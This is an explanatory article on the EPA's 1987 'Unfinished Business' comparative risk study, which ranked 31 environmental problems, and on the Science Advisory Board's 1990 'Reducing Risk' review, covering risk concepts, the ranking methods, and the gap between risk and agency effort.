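# Comparative risk assessment at the EPA and the mismatch between risks and priorities

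## Why did the EPA set out to compare environmental risks?

Comparative risk assessment is a way of setting priorities among problems that have little in common. People list the problems, estimate the risk of each by the same criteria, and rank them, so that officials can check whether money, staff, rules and research go where the risk is largest. The United States Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates pollution, provided the model with *Unfinished Business*, a February 1987 staff study that ranked 31 environmental problems. States, tribes and cities ran their own comparative risk projects over the following decade.

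The EPA was sixteen years old when its administrator, Lee Thomas, asked for the study. It had programs for air, water, waste and pesticides, but no office was required to determine which environmental problem was the worst. This was because of the laws the agency worked under and the way it drew up its budget. The argument depends on a few terms that people often use interchangeably.

### Hazard, exposure and risk

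Mill Creek, Montana, was a tiny town near a copper smelter. David Wann, a technical writer in the EPA's Denver office, told its story in *Environmental Risk*, the November 1987 issue of the agency's magazine, EPA Journal. Between 1884 and 1980 the smelter's owner, the Anaconda Minerals Company, produced more than 185 million cubic yards of tailings, the crushed rock left over from processing ore, along with flue dust and other wastes. The waste contained arsenic, which causes skin and lung cancer. Arsenic is the hazard here, the thing that can do harm, and exposure is how much of it reaches people and by what route. Dust had gotten into the town's houses and furniture, and one of the figures the assessors most needed was how much soil a typical child swallows in a year of play.

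Boyd (2024), in *De-Risking Environmental Law*, gives the usual formal definition of risk as the probability of a bad outcome multiplied by its consequence. The quantity of a pollutant is therefore a poor guide to its risk. Charles Elkins, who directed the EPA's Office of Toxic Substances, explained in EPA Journal that a company releasing 100 tons of one chemical is not necessarily twice as big a problem as a company releasing 50 tons of another. The chemicals may differ in toxicity and in the number of people exposed to them.

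The number of people exposed can change which risk ranks first. Suppose 500 people living near a smelter each have a 1-in-1,000 lifetime chance of getting cancer from it, and 50 million people each have a 1-in-100,000 chance from an ordinary household exposure. Each neighbor of the smelter faces 100 times the risk of each householder, so an assessor who ranks by danger to the individual will put the smelter first. But the expected number of cancers is 0.5 around the smelter (500 × 1/1,000) and 500 from the household exposure (50 million × 1/100,000), so an assessor who ranks by total cases will put the household exposure first.

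Risk assessment is the scientific work of producing such estimates. As Boyd recounts, it settled in the early 1980s into four steps, which a 1983 report of the National Research Council set out. Applied to Mill Creek, they run as follows:

- Hazard identification: does arsenic cause cancer in people?
- Dose-response assessment: how much does the chance of cancer rise with each increase in dose?
- Exposure assessment: how large a dose do the residents actually get?
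- Risk characterization: what chance of harm results, and how uncertain is the estimate?

Risk management means deciding what to do, based on the risk assessment as well as cost, available technology, the law and public concern. In Mill Creek, laboratory tests found elevated arsenic in the urine of preschool children. The EPA concluded that cleaning the houses would not work because the dust would inevitably come back. Officials then compared the cost of removing millions of tons of soil with the cost of moving the residents, and chose to move them.

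Inherent risk is the risk that would exist without controls. At Mill Creek, it is the risk to a family living unprotected in the dust. Residual risk is what remains with current controls in place, and at Mill Creek it is far smaller than the inherent risk once the families have left. Anyone comparing problems has to choose between the two measures, because a low residual risk can mean either that a problem was never serious or that controls are keeping a serious risk low.

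Risk assessment had critics from the start. Ellen Silbergeld, a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, objected in EPA Journal that assessors could quantify only cancer risks, so disputes over cancer estimates crowded out better-established harms. She wrote that regulators had spent years debating whether formaldehyde and dioxin were carcinogens, although both had clearly identified effects on the immune system. Boyd goes further, arguing that quantitative risk assessment has mainly constrained agencies. The EPA's reassessment of the cancer risk from dioxin, for example, has gone on for more than thirty years. However, the delays Boyd cites come from attempts to produce defensible numbers for single chemicals. Roughly ranking broad problems requires less precision, though it is still biased toward harms that have been quantified.

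### A law for each kind of pollution

A presidential reorganization plan created the EPA in 1970 from parts of other federal agencies, so it had no founding statute that stated an overall mission. *Protecting Human Health and the Environment Through Improved Management* (1988), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, described an agency with a budget of about $5 billion, organized around the media and substances it regulated: air, water, land, hazardous wastes, pesticides and toxic substances. The EPA's duties came from about a dozen separate laws, according to GAO's *Meeting Public Expectations With Limited Resources* (1991). Congress had written most of them during the 1970s, one at a time, as each threat came to notice. Program offices grew up to match the laws, and each tended to look only at pollution in its own medium.

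The laws treated risk differently. The pesticide statute required the EPA to weigh a product's danger against its economic and social benefits, while Thomas told EPA Journal that other statutes specifically barred the agency from considering cost. Some laws also overlapped. GAO noted that three laws protected drinking water from chemical pollution, two of them written for hazardous waste. Because each office was responsible for one medium, one office's success could create a problem for another. For example, removing contaminants from sewage or smokestack gases leaves a sludge that may itself be toxic and must then be buried or burned.

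During the 1980s Congress expanded the EPA's duties faster than its budget. Amendments to the hazardous waste law in 1984 created a program for underground storage tanks. In 1986 Congress told the EPA to regulate 83 specific contaminants in drinking water and to set standards for dealing with asbestos in school buildings. The agency's operating budget, in constant 1982 dollars, had fallen from $1.7 billion in 1979 to $1.0 billion in 1983, and it did not return to its 1979 level until 1991. These GAO figures exclude Superfund, the program for cleaning up abandoned hazardous waste sites, as well as grants for sewage treatment plants and leaking tanks, so they show the decline in funding for ordinary regulatory work.

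Congress wrote detailed instructions for the EPA, which could not carry them all out. Terry Davies of The Conservation Foundation, a research group, blamed mutual distrust for the level of detail. In Davies's account in EPA Journal, members of Congress believed that agencies would not act unless the law spelled everything out. Few members had ever run a program, so the details were often unworkable. Each new law then worked worse in practice than the one before, which members took as further proof that the agency was stalling.

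### How the agency set priorities

The fullest inside account of how the EPA set priorities is *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* (1987), by Richard Morgenstern, who directed the agency's Office of Policy Analysis. The EPA did not follow the textbook ideal, in which an agency would list every project it might undertake, rank the projects by their health and ecological benefits, and work down the list until the budget ran out.

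Statutes determined most of the EPA's choices. Recent laws set out what the agency had to do, the deadlines, and the consequences of missing them. The EPA didn't have enough money to meet every requirement, and the laws gave no guidance on which to let slip. Nobody accepted more important work as an excuse for missing a goal. An official in the water program had nothing to gain from asking whether air pollution was worse, because the water deadlines would still have applied.

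Budgeting was also incremental. Managers argued over whether a program should get slightly more money, slightly less or the same, and did not examine the much larger base of existing spending. In *Comparative Risk* (1997), Gutenson, an EPA analyst, says a former boss compared the process to rowing a boat, with everyone facing backward. Each year the staff took the last budget and worked out what would happen with five percent more or less.

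Hardly anyone compared whole EPA programs to see which gave the better return. The agency did compare proposed regulations. Its analysts calculated what each new rule would cost per cancer case prevented, and applied a similar cut-off across rules. The agency's toxicologists, engineers and ecologists gave opinions within their own specialties but had little part in setting priorities, although Morgenstern thought their judgment was most useful where data were lacking.

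Older programs had also built up loyal staff, outside supporters and monitoring and toxicological data, which helped to justify more spending on them. Programs for newly recognized problems, such as radon seeping into houses from the soil, had poor data and few supporters. Outside pressure also focused on individual programs. Homeowners worried about a nearby waste site were not swayed by hearing that other sites scored higher on the agency's ranking system.

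Morgenstern directed the office that produced *Unfinished Business* and had good reason to make the EPA's old way of working look bad by comparison. But GAO's auditors saw much the same problems, and in 1988 GAO recommended that the EPA rank its priorities, state them in measurable terms and tie its planning more closely to its budget. Morgenstern blamed the EPA as well as Congress. In his account, Congress was generally right to set the agenda, but the EPA kept seeking more guidance from Congress when it could have chosen openly among conflicting goals or asked for changes in the law.

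This had mattered little in 1970, when soot, smoke and raw sewage were the obvious problems to start with. By the mid-1980s the EPA had controls on many of the visible sources, and the newer concerns (radon, acid rain, hazardous waste, carbon dioxide buildup) were slow, uncertain and hard to see. In the EPA Journal interview, Thomas said that the last five percent of a pollutant is usually the hardest and most expensive to remove, and that an administrator has to ask whether the same money would do more good on another problem. The EPA could not answer that question by building its budget program by program.

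### Trials in five places

The EPA's policy staff had already tried comparing risks locally. In the Integrated Environmental Management Projects of the 1980s, they worked with communities in Santa Clara, California; Philadelphia; Baltimore; Denver; and the Kanawha Valley in West Virginia. According to Gutenson, the plan was to use a numerical estimate of risk as the common measure for air, water and land, so that local officials could set priorities across all three and notice when a rule merely moved pollution from one to another.

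The electronics industry in Santa Clara Valley had a reputation for cleanliness until 1981, when an underground tank belonging to a San Jose semiconductor manufacturer was found to be leaking TCA, an industrial solvent. Other firms checked their tanks and found hundreds more contaminated sites, and the pollution had reached dozens of drinking water wells. By the time the EPA proposed its project there in 1983, residents feared birth defects and the community had begun to pass its own rules on storing chemicals.

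Nancy Ianni, a San Jose council member, and Keith Hinman, the EPA's project manager, had both helped to run the project, and they were frank about its failures when they reviewed the results in EPA Journal. Laboratory tests and population studies could not establish whether TCA in the water would cause birth defects, the question that had prompted the project. Local people found the analyses slow and hard to follow, and some had hoped for plainer answers. The project's benefits came from examining the risks together. It narrowed a general fear about groundwater to a specific group who could be helped, the users of small private wells. It also drew attention to smog from cars, which had not prompted public protests, when ozone and carbon monoxide levels were starting to rise.

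The projects were a discouraging model for the whole country. Each cost more than $1 million and took a long time, because the teams gathered new data by doing their own monitoring and modeling. According to Gutenson, cancer was the only health effect they dealt with, although Santa Clara had at first hoped to cover more. The advisory committees that the EPA set up usually disbanded when a project ended, and local planning went on much as before. Santa Clara was trying to avoid this with a permanent council on toxic chemicals, which local governments had put up money for.

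One finding nevertheless made a larger comparison look feasible. Gutenson, citing an internal EPA memorandum from 1988, reports that the analyses were often not scientifically credible enough to support decisions on particular pollutants, but were always credible enough to set priorities among problems. The memorandum came from the office responsible for the projects, so "always" may be an exaggeration. If the finding was even roughly right, an agency that wanted only a ranking could use the data it already had and skip the expensive fieldwork.

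The agency's leaders also supported the idea. EPA Journal's *Protecting Public Health* (1984) credits William Ruckelshaus, Thomas's predecessor, with making risk assessment and risk management basic tools of the agency. Thomas continued to use them, and in 1986 he asked the staff to compare the risks of the major environmental problems "given existing levels of control", meaning the residual risk left after those controls. Frederick Allen, who served on the task force, explained Thomas's reasoning in EPA Journal: when resources are limited, it may be wise to attend first to the problems that pose the greatest risks. The request did not cover the cost of reducing the risks. About 75 of the agency's managers and technical experts, from every program, did the work.

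## How did the 1987 study rank 31 problems, and what did it find?

The task force first divided environmental problems into 31 areas that roughly followed the EPA's programs and statutes. It could also have divided them by pollutant, by type of source or by the route through which pollution reaches people, but, as Morgenstern explains, managers would be choosing among programs when they set priorities. Abandoned hazardous waste sites, which the Superfund program handles, were therefore listed separately from active sites, which come under a different law. The list also included risks that were mainly the responsibility of other agencies, such as chemicals in consumer products, and some that the EPA had no clear authority to regulate, such as indoor air pollution.

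These boundaries affected the results. If chemicals seep from a waste site into groundwater that people drink, the harm could count as a waste problem, a drinking water problem or both. Outdoor air pollution was also split between problem areas. The EPA sets national standards for a few common "criteria" pollutants, including ozone, lead and sulfur dioxide. The cancer work group ranked criteria pollutants only 22nd in its appendix to the EPA's *Unfinished Business* (1987), because it had assigned cancer-causing particles and vapors to a different problem area, hazardous air pollutants. The group acknowledged that criteria pollutants would have ranked considerably higher under another definition.

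### The ground rules

The project formally began in May 1986 and took about nine months. The participants split into four work groups on cancer, other harm to health, ecological damage, and welfare risk (such as damage to materials and lost visibility). Each group produced its own ranking, and nobody tried to combine the four, which would have required a common unit of harm. Morgenstern asks whether people care more about a low risk of birth defects in future generations or about more stomach illness today, and admits that the EPA did not know.

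All four groups set out to assess residual risk, as Thomas had asked. This suited a study of unfinished work but limited how the EPA could use the rankings. A high residual risk suggested that more effort might help, but a low one did not show what would happen if the EPA cut the program. Morgenstern therefore says that the results directly informed only decisions about where to invest.

The task force also left four things out:

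- how far anyone could control the risk, technically or at reasonable cost
- the qualities of a risk that matter to people, such as whether it is voluntary, familiar or fairly shared
- the benefits of the activity that causes the risk
- whether the law or the public had given the EPA a mandate to act

Leaving out controllability made the project more manageable. According to Morgenstern, it also made the project less threatening to the participants, who came from the programs they were ranking, because a low rank was not a recommendation to cut a colleague's budget. The EPA's ecological work group did not strictly follow this rule. It listed difficulty of control among the reasons for its rankings, and noted that controls on ozone depletion and global warming would need international cooperation that would be very hard to obtain.

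### Filling the gaps with judgment

The groups worked from existing data, which was scarcer and poorer than they had hoped. Morgenstern describes the project as expert opinion rather than objective, quantitative analysis, citing hazardous air pollutants as an example.

The EPA had reasonably good data on emissions, exposure and health effects for about 30 of these chemicals. On that evidence, the health risk was moderately high compared with other problems. But hundreds or even thousands of other chemicals might belong in the same category, and the EPA knew little or nothing about them. They could make the total risk much larger, or they could add little if the EPA had studied the worst chemicals first. The health work groups did not have enough data to tell which was true, so they had to use their judgment.

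The EPA's non-cancer work group studied six hazardous air pollutants and estimated that they accounted for less than 3 percent of that problem area's non-cancer risk. It thought it was probably seeing only "the tip of the iceberg". The group tried several mathematical methods to scale up from the chemicals it had studied to whole problem areas. Four areas moved between high and medium risk depending on the method: hazardous air pollutants, pesticide residues on food, workers' exposure to chemicals, and consumer products. The group ranked all four as high, partly because it had studied so little of each.

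This choice bears on the study's best-known finding, the task force's list of high risks that received little EPA effort. Pesticides, worker exposure and consumer products are all on that list. They also ranked near the top for cancer, but the cancer group had relied on much the same reasoning.

### How the cancer group reached its numbers

Cancer was easier to quantify than other harm to health because the EPA treated all cancers as equivalent and could count cases. An estimate for a chemical started with its potency, the extra lifetime risk of cancer from taking in one unit of the chemical throughout life. For most chemicals, the potency came from tests on animals at high doses. EPA scientists extended the results to the much lower doses people receive, using a model in which risk at low doses rises in proportion to dose. Unless they had evidence otherwise, they also assumed that people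 are as sensitive as the most sensitive species tested.

The EPA then estimated the number of cancers by multiplying a chemical's potency by the concentration people breathed and the number of people exposed. Its potency figure for benzene in air was a lifetime cancer risk of 8.3 in a million for each microgram per cubic meter. If, for example, 10 million people breathed 10 micrograms per cubic meter all their lives, the expected number of cancers would be 10,000,000 × 10 × 0.0000083, or 830, which is about 12 a year over a 70-year lifetime. The EPA regarded such figures as plausible upper limits, meaning the true number was unlikely to be higher and could be much lower.

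The cancer group collected the existing estimates on data sheets, sorted the problem areas into five categories, and then ranked them within each category by consensus. The table shows ten of the results, with the evidence for each.

| Cancer rank | Problem area | Estimated cancers a year | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tie) | Indoor radon | 5,000–20,000 | Lung cancers from exposure at home, some of them caused jointly with smoking |
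| 1 (tie) | Worker exposure to chemicals | About 250 | Four substances, out of more than 20,000 |
| 3 | Pesticide residues on food | About 6,000 | Seven pesticides, scaled up to 200 possible carcinogens |
| 4 (tie) | Indoor air pollution other than radon | 3,500–6,500 | Mostly tobacco smoke; other pollutants from monitoring in 600 homes |
| 4 (tie) | Consumer products | 100–135 | Four chemicals, out of about 10,000 |
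| 6 | Hazardous air pollutants | About 2,000 | 20 substances |
| 7 | Ozone depletion | 10,000 extra deaths a year in 2100 | Projection of skin cancer from increased ultraviolet light |
| 8 | Abandoned hazardous waste sites (Superfund) | Just over 1,000 | Six chemicals at 35 sites, scaled up to about 25,000 sites |
| 13 | Active hazardous waste sites | Probably under 100 | No national estimate |
| 19 | Underground storage tanks | Under 1 | Benzene only |

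The ranks often differ from the order of the estimated case counts. Worker exposure tied with radon for first place, though its estimate of 250 cases was at most a twentieth of radon's. The group ranked it that high because it had figures for only four of the many thousands of substances that workers encounter, while the radon estimate covered more or less the whole problem. Consumer products tied for fourth for the same reason.

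Missing data raised some problems in the ranking and lowered others, including ozone depletion. The group wrote that ozone depletion would rank higher if the projections were correct, but placed it seventh because they were so uncertain. The group admitted that it could not tell how differences in confidence between problems had biased the order.

The Superfund estimate was an extrapolation from 35 sites to roughly 700 times as many. Most of the cancer risk from abandoned sites came from drinking contaminated groundwater, yet drinking water, with an estimated 400 to 1,000 cases, ranked lower as a problem area than the sites did. The group explained that the drinking water figure used contaminants that surveys had detected in public supplies, while the Superfund figure was a projection. Superfund may therefore have ranked somewhat too high for cancer.

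Storage tanks may have ranked too low because they were the only problem area for which the group assumed that people would protect themselves, for example by refusing to drink water that tasted bad. Dropping that assumption would raise the cancer estimate for tanks, but it would have to rise several thousandfold to match radon's. The conclusion that radon causes far more cancer than leaking tanks therefore seems sound.

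Radon's ranking also had firmer support than most because its risk estimate came from human data, whereas most of the chemical estimates depended on animal tests and upper limits. Worker exposure tied with radon but concerns people on the job, so *EPA's perspective on risks from residential radon exposure*, a later paper on the agency's radon program, treats radon as the most serious environmental carcinogen facing the general public.

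Several members of the cancer group were uneasy about numbering the problems because they doubted that anyone could tell two or three adjacent problems apart. Others thought numbers were acceptable if the report stated the uncertainty clearly. The group compromised by publishing the numbers within broad categories and warned readers against relying heavily on small differences in rank. It thought other experts might have reached somewhat, but not drastically, different conclusions.

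### Other harm to health and to ecosystems

The non-cancer group had no common unit to count, as the cancer group had with cancer cases. The effects it considered ranged from teeth discolored by fluoride to death from pesticide poisoning. For such effects, most EPA programs identified a dose they considered safe and tried to keep exposure below it. That approach provides little information about how many people exposed above that dose will become ill, or how severely.

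The group had to devise its own method. For each problem area, it picked a few chemicals that seemed representative and scored them on the severity of their effects, their potency and the extent of human exposure. It then combined the scores, adjusted for the chemicals it had not studied, and rated the problem area high, medium or low. Based on the scores, total risk appeared to differ by a factor of about 100 or more between adjacent categories. If so, most errors in the data would not move a problem from low to high, although the results for four areas had already shown that the line between medium and high could shift.

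Radon is an example of how the division into four groups affected the rankings. Modeling suggested perhaps 200 cases a year of serious genetic damage and birth defects, enough for a high ranking. The non-cancer health group lowered radon to medium because it doubted the estimate and because genetic mutation is closely related to cancer, which another group covered.

Abandoned waste sites, active waste sites and storage tanks all ranked low. Their pollution generally reached moderate or small numbers of people, indirectly and at doses not far above the safe level. Drinking water ranked high, mainly because of disinfection by-products, lead from pipes, and germs, reasons the group thought might surprise the public. Chemicals leaking from waste disposal contributed little to the danger.

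Unlike the other groups, the ecological group had to consider whole ecosystems, and tests on a single species often reveal little about how a lake or forest will respond. The group dropped five problem areas that posed little or no ecological risk, including indoor air pollution, and combined or redefined others until it had 22. It then drew on an expert panel convened by the Ecosystems Research Center at Cornell University. The panel had divided the natural world into 16 types of ecosystem and listed 26 kinds of stress on them, such as toxic organic chemicals in water. The group judged how badly each problem would disrupt the structure and functioning of ecosystems, over how large an area, and how long recovery would take.

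The study's ecological work group placed 19 problems in six rank groups and left three others unranked because it was too unsure about them to rank them. Ozone depletion and global warming shared the top group. Both could severely, and perhaps irreversibly, damage natural systems worldwide. The second group contained the physical alteration of rivers, wetlands and estuaries, and waste from mining and from oil and gas extraction. Abandoned waste sites were in the fifth group, while active waste sites and storage tanks were in the bottom group because their effects were usually small and local.

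The ecological group acknowledged that when problems are ranked through discussion and with weak data, as its own were, well-known issues may "float to the top" while less visible ones go unexamined. This was an awkward admission because the study was meant to look past the most publicized problems. The group still believed that a more scientific analysis would change little, except perhaps among the lower-ranked problems. Nobody outside the agency had tested that belief. The non-cancer group noted that its own work had not been externally peer reviewed, and the Science Advisory Board's Relative Risk Reduction Strategies Committee did not report on the study until 1990.

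### Risk, effort and public concern compared

No problem ranked high for all four types of risk or low for all four. Radon and other indoor air pollution were serious for human health but trivial for ecosystems. Global warming was close to the reverse. The cancer group knew of no way it could cause cancer, and the non-cancer group left it unranked.

The task force then compared its rankings with the EPA's own effort and with public opinion. To gauge public opinion, it made what Allen, in EPA Journal, calls a rough analysis of the Roper Organization's national polls from 1984 to 1986. The following table shows all three for nine problem areas. The ecological groups run from 1, the highest risk, to 6. Morgenstern reports welfare risk and EPA effort only in broad terms. The numbers under public concern are positions in Allen's list of 15 problems.

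| Problem area | Cancer risk | Other health risk | Ecological risk | Welfare risk | EPA effort | Public concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor radon | 1 (tie) | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Not listed separately |
| Other indoor air pollution | 4 (tie) | High | Low | Low | Low | Low (10) |
| Worker exposure to chemicals | 1 (tie) | High | Low | Low | Low | Medium (6) |
| Consumer products | 4 (tie) | High | Low | Low | Low | Low (11) |
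| Ozone depletion | 7 | Medium | Group 1 | Medium or high | Low | Not listed |
| Global warming | None identified | Unranked | Group 1 | High | Low | Low (15) |
| Abandoned waste sites (Superfund) | 8 | Low | Group 5 | Medium or low | High | High (1, as chemical waste disposal) |
| Active hazardous waste sites | 13 | Low | Group 6 | Medium or low | High | High (1, as chemical waste disposal) |
| Underground storage tanks | 19 | Low | Group 6 | Medium or low | High | Not listed |

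The first six problems posed a relatively high risk of at least one kind but received little EPA effort, while the last three posed medium or low risks and received a great deal. Where the polls covered the same problems, the EPA's effort mostly followed public concern. Chemical waste ranked first among the public's 15 worries, and global warming ranked last.

The activist newsletter Rachel's Hazardous Waste News said in *EPA Staff Ranks Environmental Problems According to Danger* (1987) that the EPA's staff had found the agency "missing the boat". Its list of neglected high risks also included polluted runoff into rivers and lakes, and discharges into estuaries and coastal waters. Thomas was more tentative when he released the report, calling it "the first few sketchy lines" of a possible future for environmental protection.

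His caution was reasonable, because the comparison was coarse. Allen's list has no entry for ozone depletion or storage tanks, and none specifically for radon, so a third of the problems in the table have no direct measure of public concern. Morgenstern sorts EPA effort into high and low without giving dollar figures. Some of the low effort reflected the limits of the EPA's job. The cancer group pointed out that other federal agencies had primary responsibility for most chemical exposures at work and from consumer products, and that radon and other indoor air pollution were not well suited to ordinary regulation.

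Accidental releases of toxic chemicals did not fit the pattern. The public ranked accidents at chemical plants third, but the EPA put little effort into the problem. The experts ranked accidental releases 25th for cancer, high for other health effects, and in the fifth of six groups for ecological damage. Morgenstern lists them among the relatively high risks, while Allen, another EPA official writing about the same study in the same year, puts them in a group that was mixed or medium to low. Both descriptions were possible because there was no agreed way to combine the four rankings.

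The same difficulty affects Superfund. Abandoned sites ranked fairly high for cancer, at eighth, and count as a medium or low risk only when the other rankings are included. Because the task force knew how worried the public was about hazardous waste, it rechecked its rankings of both active and abandoned sites. According to Allen, it concluded that waste posed a very serious risk in certain places, but that relatively few people lived close enough to be directly affected. The cancer group had ranked mainly by the total number of cases, and noted separately that the risk to individuals near some sites could be very high. Ranking by individual risk could have moved the sites up. It is a separate question whether the public's ranking was a mistake or reflected concern for other features of risk, such as who bears it.

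The task force called the mismatch between risk and the EPA's effort "not necessarily inappropriate", since some problems ranked low because the agency had put so much work into controlling them. Morgenstern's example is the pollution that factories and city sewage systems discharge into rivers and lakes. Effort there might have to stay high just to keep the risk from rising.

Morgenstern did not think this explained the low ranking of hazardous waste, whose risks appeared low even without a long history of heavy spending. But the ecological group, which put active waste sites in its bottom category, noted that they were highly controlled. If that control kept the risk down, active sites were more like factory discharges than Morgenstern allowed, and cutting the program could have raised the risk again.

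## What did the Science Advisory Board accept and reject in 1990?

William Reilly, who became the EPA's administrator early in 1989, had noticed *Unfinished Business* while running the World Wildlife Fund and The Conservation Foundation. Alvin Alm, a former deputy administrator, recalled in the March/April 1991 issue of EPA Journal, *Setting Environmental Priorities*, that the study had impressed the agency's senior staff but barely affected its priorities. Reilly wanted outside experts to go through a similar exercise and chose the Science Advisory Board (SAB), a panel of independent scientists and engineers that Congress had established in 1978 to advise the EPA.

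In *Aiming Before We Shoot*, the speech releasing the board's findings, Reilly (1990) told the National Press Club that environmental policy had followed a "ready-fire-aim" principle. He compared it to the video game Space Invaders, in which players shoot at every ship on the screen and never run out of ammunition. Money for environmental protection, however, was limited. Reilly estimated that the country was spending more than $90 billion a year on pollution control and that existing programs would raise this to about $155 billion by 2000, both in 1986 dollars. Most of the increase would go to cleaning up land, mainly hazardous waste sites, federal facilities and leaking underground tanks. EPA staff had concluded in 1987 that waste sites and tanks already received a lot of effort relative to their risk.

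Reilly asked the EPA's Science Advisory Board to check the 1987 rankings against the latest data, find strategies for reducing the major risks, and suggest better methods of comparison. A special 39-member committee, the Relative Risk Reduction Strategies Committee, wrote the board's response, *Reducing Risk* (1990). Its co-chairs were Raymond Loehr, a civil engineer at the University of Texas who also chaired the full board, and Jonathan Lash, who ran Vermont's natural resources agency. The members came from universities, state governments, public interest groups and companies including General Motors, Union Carbide and the waste firm Browning-Ferris.

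The committee had three subcommittees. William Cooper, a zoologist at Michigan State University, led the one on ecology and welfare, and Arthur Upton of New York University led the one on human health. Alm led the third, on strategic options for reducing risk. As deputy administrator, he had ordered an earlier staff study of risk-based priorities, which led to *Unfinished Business*. Frederick Allen, who had served on the 1987 task force, coordinated the committee's staff. The committee was therefore likely to favor comparing risks in principle, but Cooper's and Upton's groups, which reviewed the rankings, found a good deal wrong with them.

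### Faults in the 1987 list

The board praised the EPA's staff for putting aside loyalty to their own programs. It agreed with them that the agency's spending bore little relation to risk, but gave no budget figures of its own. It valued the 1987 study less for the accuracy of its rankings than for comparing the risks at all.

The EPA Science Advisory Board objected mainly to the list of 31 problem areas. The staff had compared pollutants, such as those in air and drinking water, with sources of pollution, such as oil spills and mining waste, and with the people exposed, such as workers and consumers. One chemical could therefore appear under several headings. Benzene, for example, is a hazardous air pollutant when a factory's neighbors breathe it, a worker exposure when its employees do, and a storage tank problem when gasoline leaks into a well. Most of the problem areas also covered so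 many different substances that the Board saw no rigorous way to check their rankings.

The staff had matched the list to the EPA's laws and programs, and the board complained that this left out habitat loss and the decline in genetic diversity. The complaint was slightly overstated, since the 1987 ecological group had placed the physical alteration of rivers, wetlands and estuaries in its second-highest category, though that covered only aquatic habitats. The board wanted a ranking to include every serious environmental risk, whether or not Congress had passed a law about it.

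The data were also poor, above all on exposure. Paul Lioy, an exposure scientist in New Jersey, explained in EPA Journal that most measurements of pollutants in air, water, soil or food were not made to find out how much people took in. Assessors often filled the gap by assuming that a person spent all 70 years of life in direct contact with the pollutant. The EPA's research office had only $6.7 million for exposure research, while the National Toxicology Program, which studies how harmful chemicals are, received $72 million from one federal institute alone. Nancy Kim, a New York State health official who served on the health subcommittee, said that of roughly 70,000 chemicals in commerce, fewer than 10,000 had any data on health effects and about 100 had direct human data.

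The ecology and welfare subcommittee also rejected some of the economics behind the 1987 welfare rankings. Economists usually discount future losses, counting them as smaller the later they occur. At a rate of 5 percent a year, $1 million of damage a century from now counts as only about $7,600 today. The board considered this inappropriate for irreplaceable natural resources. It also distrusted estimates based on what people say they would pay to protect something, because few people would pay to save plankton or fungi, although valuable ecosystems depend on them. In its findings the board called the standard practice of discounting inappropriate, but in its recommendations it said only that some of the assumptions fail over long periods.

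### Why the committee did not produce a full ranking

The health subcommittee was supposed to combine cancer and other health risks in a single ranking, as far as possible, and the ecology subcommittee was to do the same for ecological and welfare risks. Neither produced a numbered list. The EPA Science Advisory Board explained that the harms took too many forms and varied widely in area and duration, and that the data rarely allowed an estimate of a problem's total risk. The health subcommittee doubted that any ranking of health risks could be accurate at the time.

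Adam Finkel, a risk analyst at the research group Resources for the Future, showed in EPA Journal how uncertain even a simple comparison of risks could be. Another scientist had compared aflatoxin, a natural carcinogen in peanut butter, with Alar, a chemical sprayed on apples, and estimated that the aflatoxin in a daily ration of peanut butter was 18 times as risky as the Alar in a daily ration of apple juice. After allowing for some of the main uncertainties about toxicity and exposure, Finkel could be 90 percent sure only that the peanut butter was somewhere between 300 times more risky and 30 times less risky than the juice. There was about a one in three chance that the juice was riskier. A problem area such as pesticides on food contains many such comparisons.

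The board concluded that subjective values "always will — and should" influence the ranking of environmental risks, however good the analysis becomes. It asked, for example, whether a risk to old people is more serious than a risk to infants, and whether cancer is worse than damage to reproduction. Lash made the same point in EPA Journal, arguing that risk means nothing until people decide which harms to count, and to which of the things they value.

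The committee still thought ranking could be useful. Its health subcommittee proposed starting again with specific toxic substances or mixtures and ranking them by people's total exposure from all sources. This would have avoided the overlapping categories, but it required the missing exposure data. Morton Lippmann, a member of the subcommittee, later told the Senate in *Statement of Dr. Morton Lippmann, Professor* that realistic numerical comparisons were possible for only a handful of chemicals. He said these were the common air pollutants that officials monitored routinely and whose effects researchers had measured in people. Hundreds of other airborne chemicals received little monitoring, and the available risk figures were designed to err on the side of safety.

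Paul Deisler, a retired Shell official on the committee, thought a provisional ranking could still help managers. He compared it to a weather report, which offers useful guidance without a guarantee.

### What it produced instead

The ecology and welfare subcommittee sorted problems into three groups and did not rank them within each group.

| Risk to ecology and welfare | Problems in the group |
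|---|---|
| High | Habitat alteration and destruction; species extinction and loss of biological diversity; ozone depletion; global climate change |
| Medium | Herbicides and pesticides; toxic chemicals, nutrients and other pollution in surface waters; acid deposition; airborne toxic chemicals |
| Low | Oil spills; groundwater pollution; radioactive substances; acid runoff to surface waters; thermal pollution |

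Mark Harwell, an ecologist on the subcommittee, described the method in EPA Journal. The members listed types of ecosystem and types of stress. For each combination they estimated how widespread the stress was, how much damage it did, and how long the ecosystem would take to recover. Harwell argued that the science of the day was easily good enough for this, because setting priorities requires only relative risks.

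Like the 1987 study, the 1990 group put ozone depletion and global warming at the top. It raised habitat loss from the second level to the first, extended the category to forests and soils, and added extinction. It put groundwater pollution in the low group, which fits the low ecological ranks that the 1987 staff had given to waste sites and storage tanks.

The two studies were not fully independent, which makes their agreement weaker confirmation. Harwell worked at Cornell University during the review, and the 1987 ecological group had relied on a Cornell panel that used a similar method.

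The health subcommittee kept to the problems on the 1987 list and named the four with the strongest evidence of high risk. It looked for problems that directly exposed many people to substances known to be harmful. This table compares its conclusions with the 1987 results.

| Problem | Cancer rank, 1987 | Other health risk, 1987 | Health subcommittee, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor air pollution | 6 (hazardous pollutants); 22 (criteria pollutants) | High (hazardous pollutants) | High, firmer evidence |
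| Worker exposure to chemicals | 1 (tie) | High | High, firmer evidence |
| Indoor pollution | 1 (tie) (radon); 4 (tie) (other) | Medium (radon); high (other) | High, firmer evidence |
| Drinking water | Below 8 | High | High, firmer evidence |
| Pesticide residues on food | 3 | High | Potentially significant, weaker data |
| Consumer products | 4 (tie) | High | Potentially significant, weaker data |
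| Abandoned waste sites | 8 | Low | Not named |

The way problems were grouped affected how they ranked. In 1987, EPA staff had split outdoor air between two problem areas. The 1990 subcommittee put carbon monoxide, benzene, lead, arsenic and ozone under one heading, and outdoor air became one of the four leading health problems.

The two groups of experts disagreed more about how to treat missing data. The 1987 cancer group had moved consumer products up its list because it had so little data on them. The 1990 subcommittee left consumer products and pesticide residues off its main list because it lacked data. Neither approach is obviously wrong. The 1987 staff were guessing at the size of the whole risk, and the 1990 subcommittee was naming the risks it could best support with evidence.

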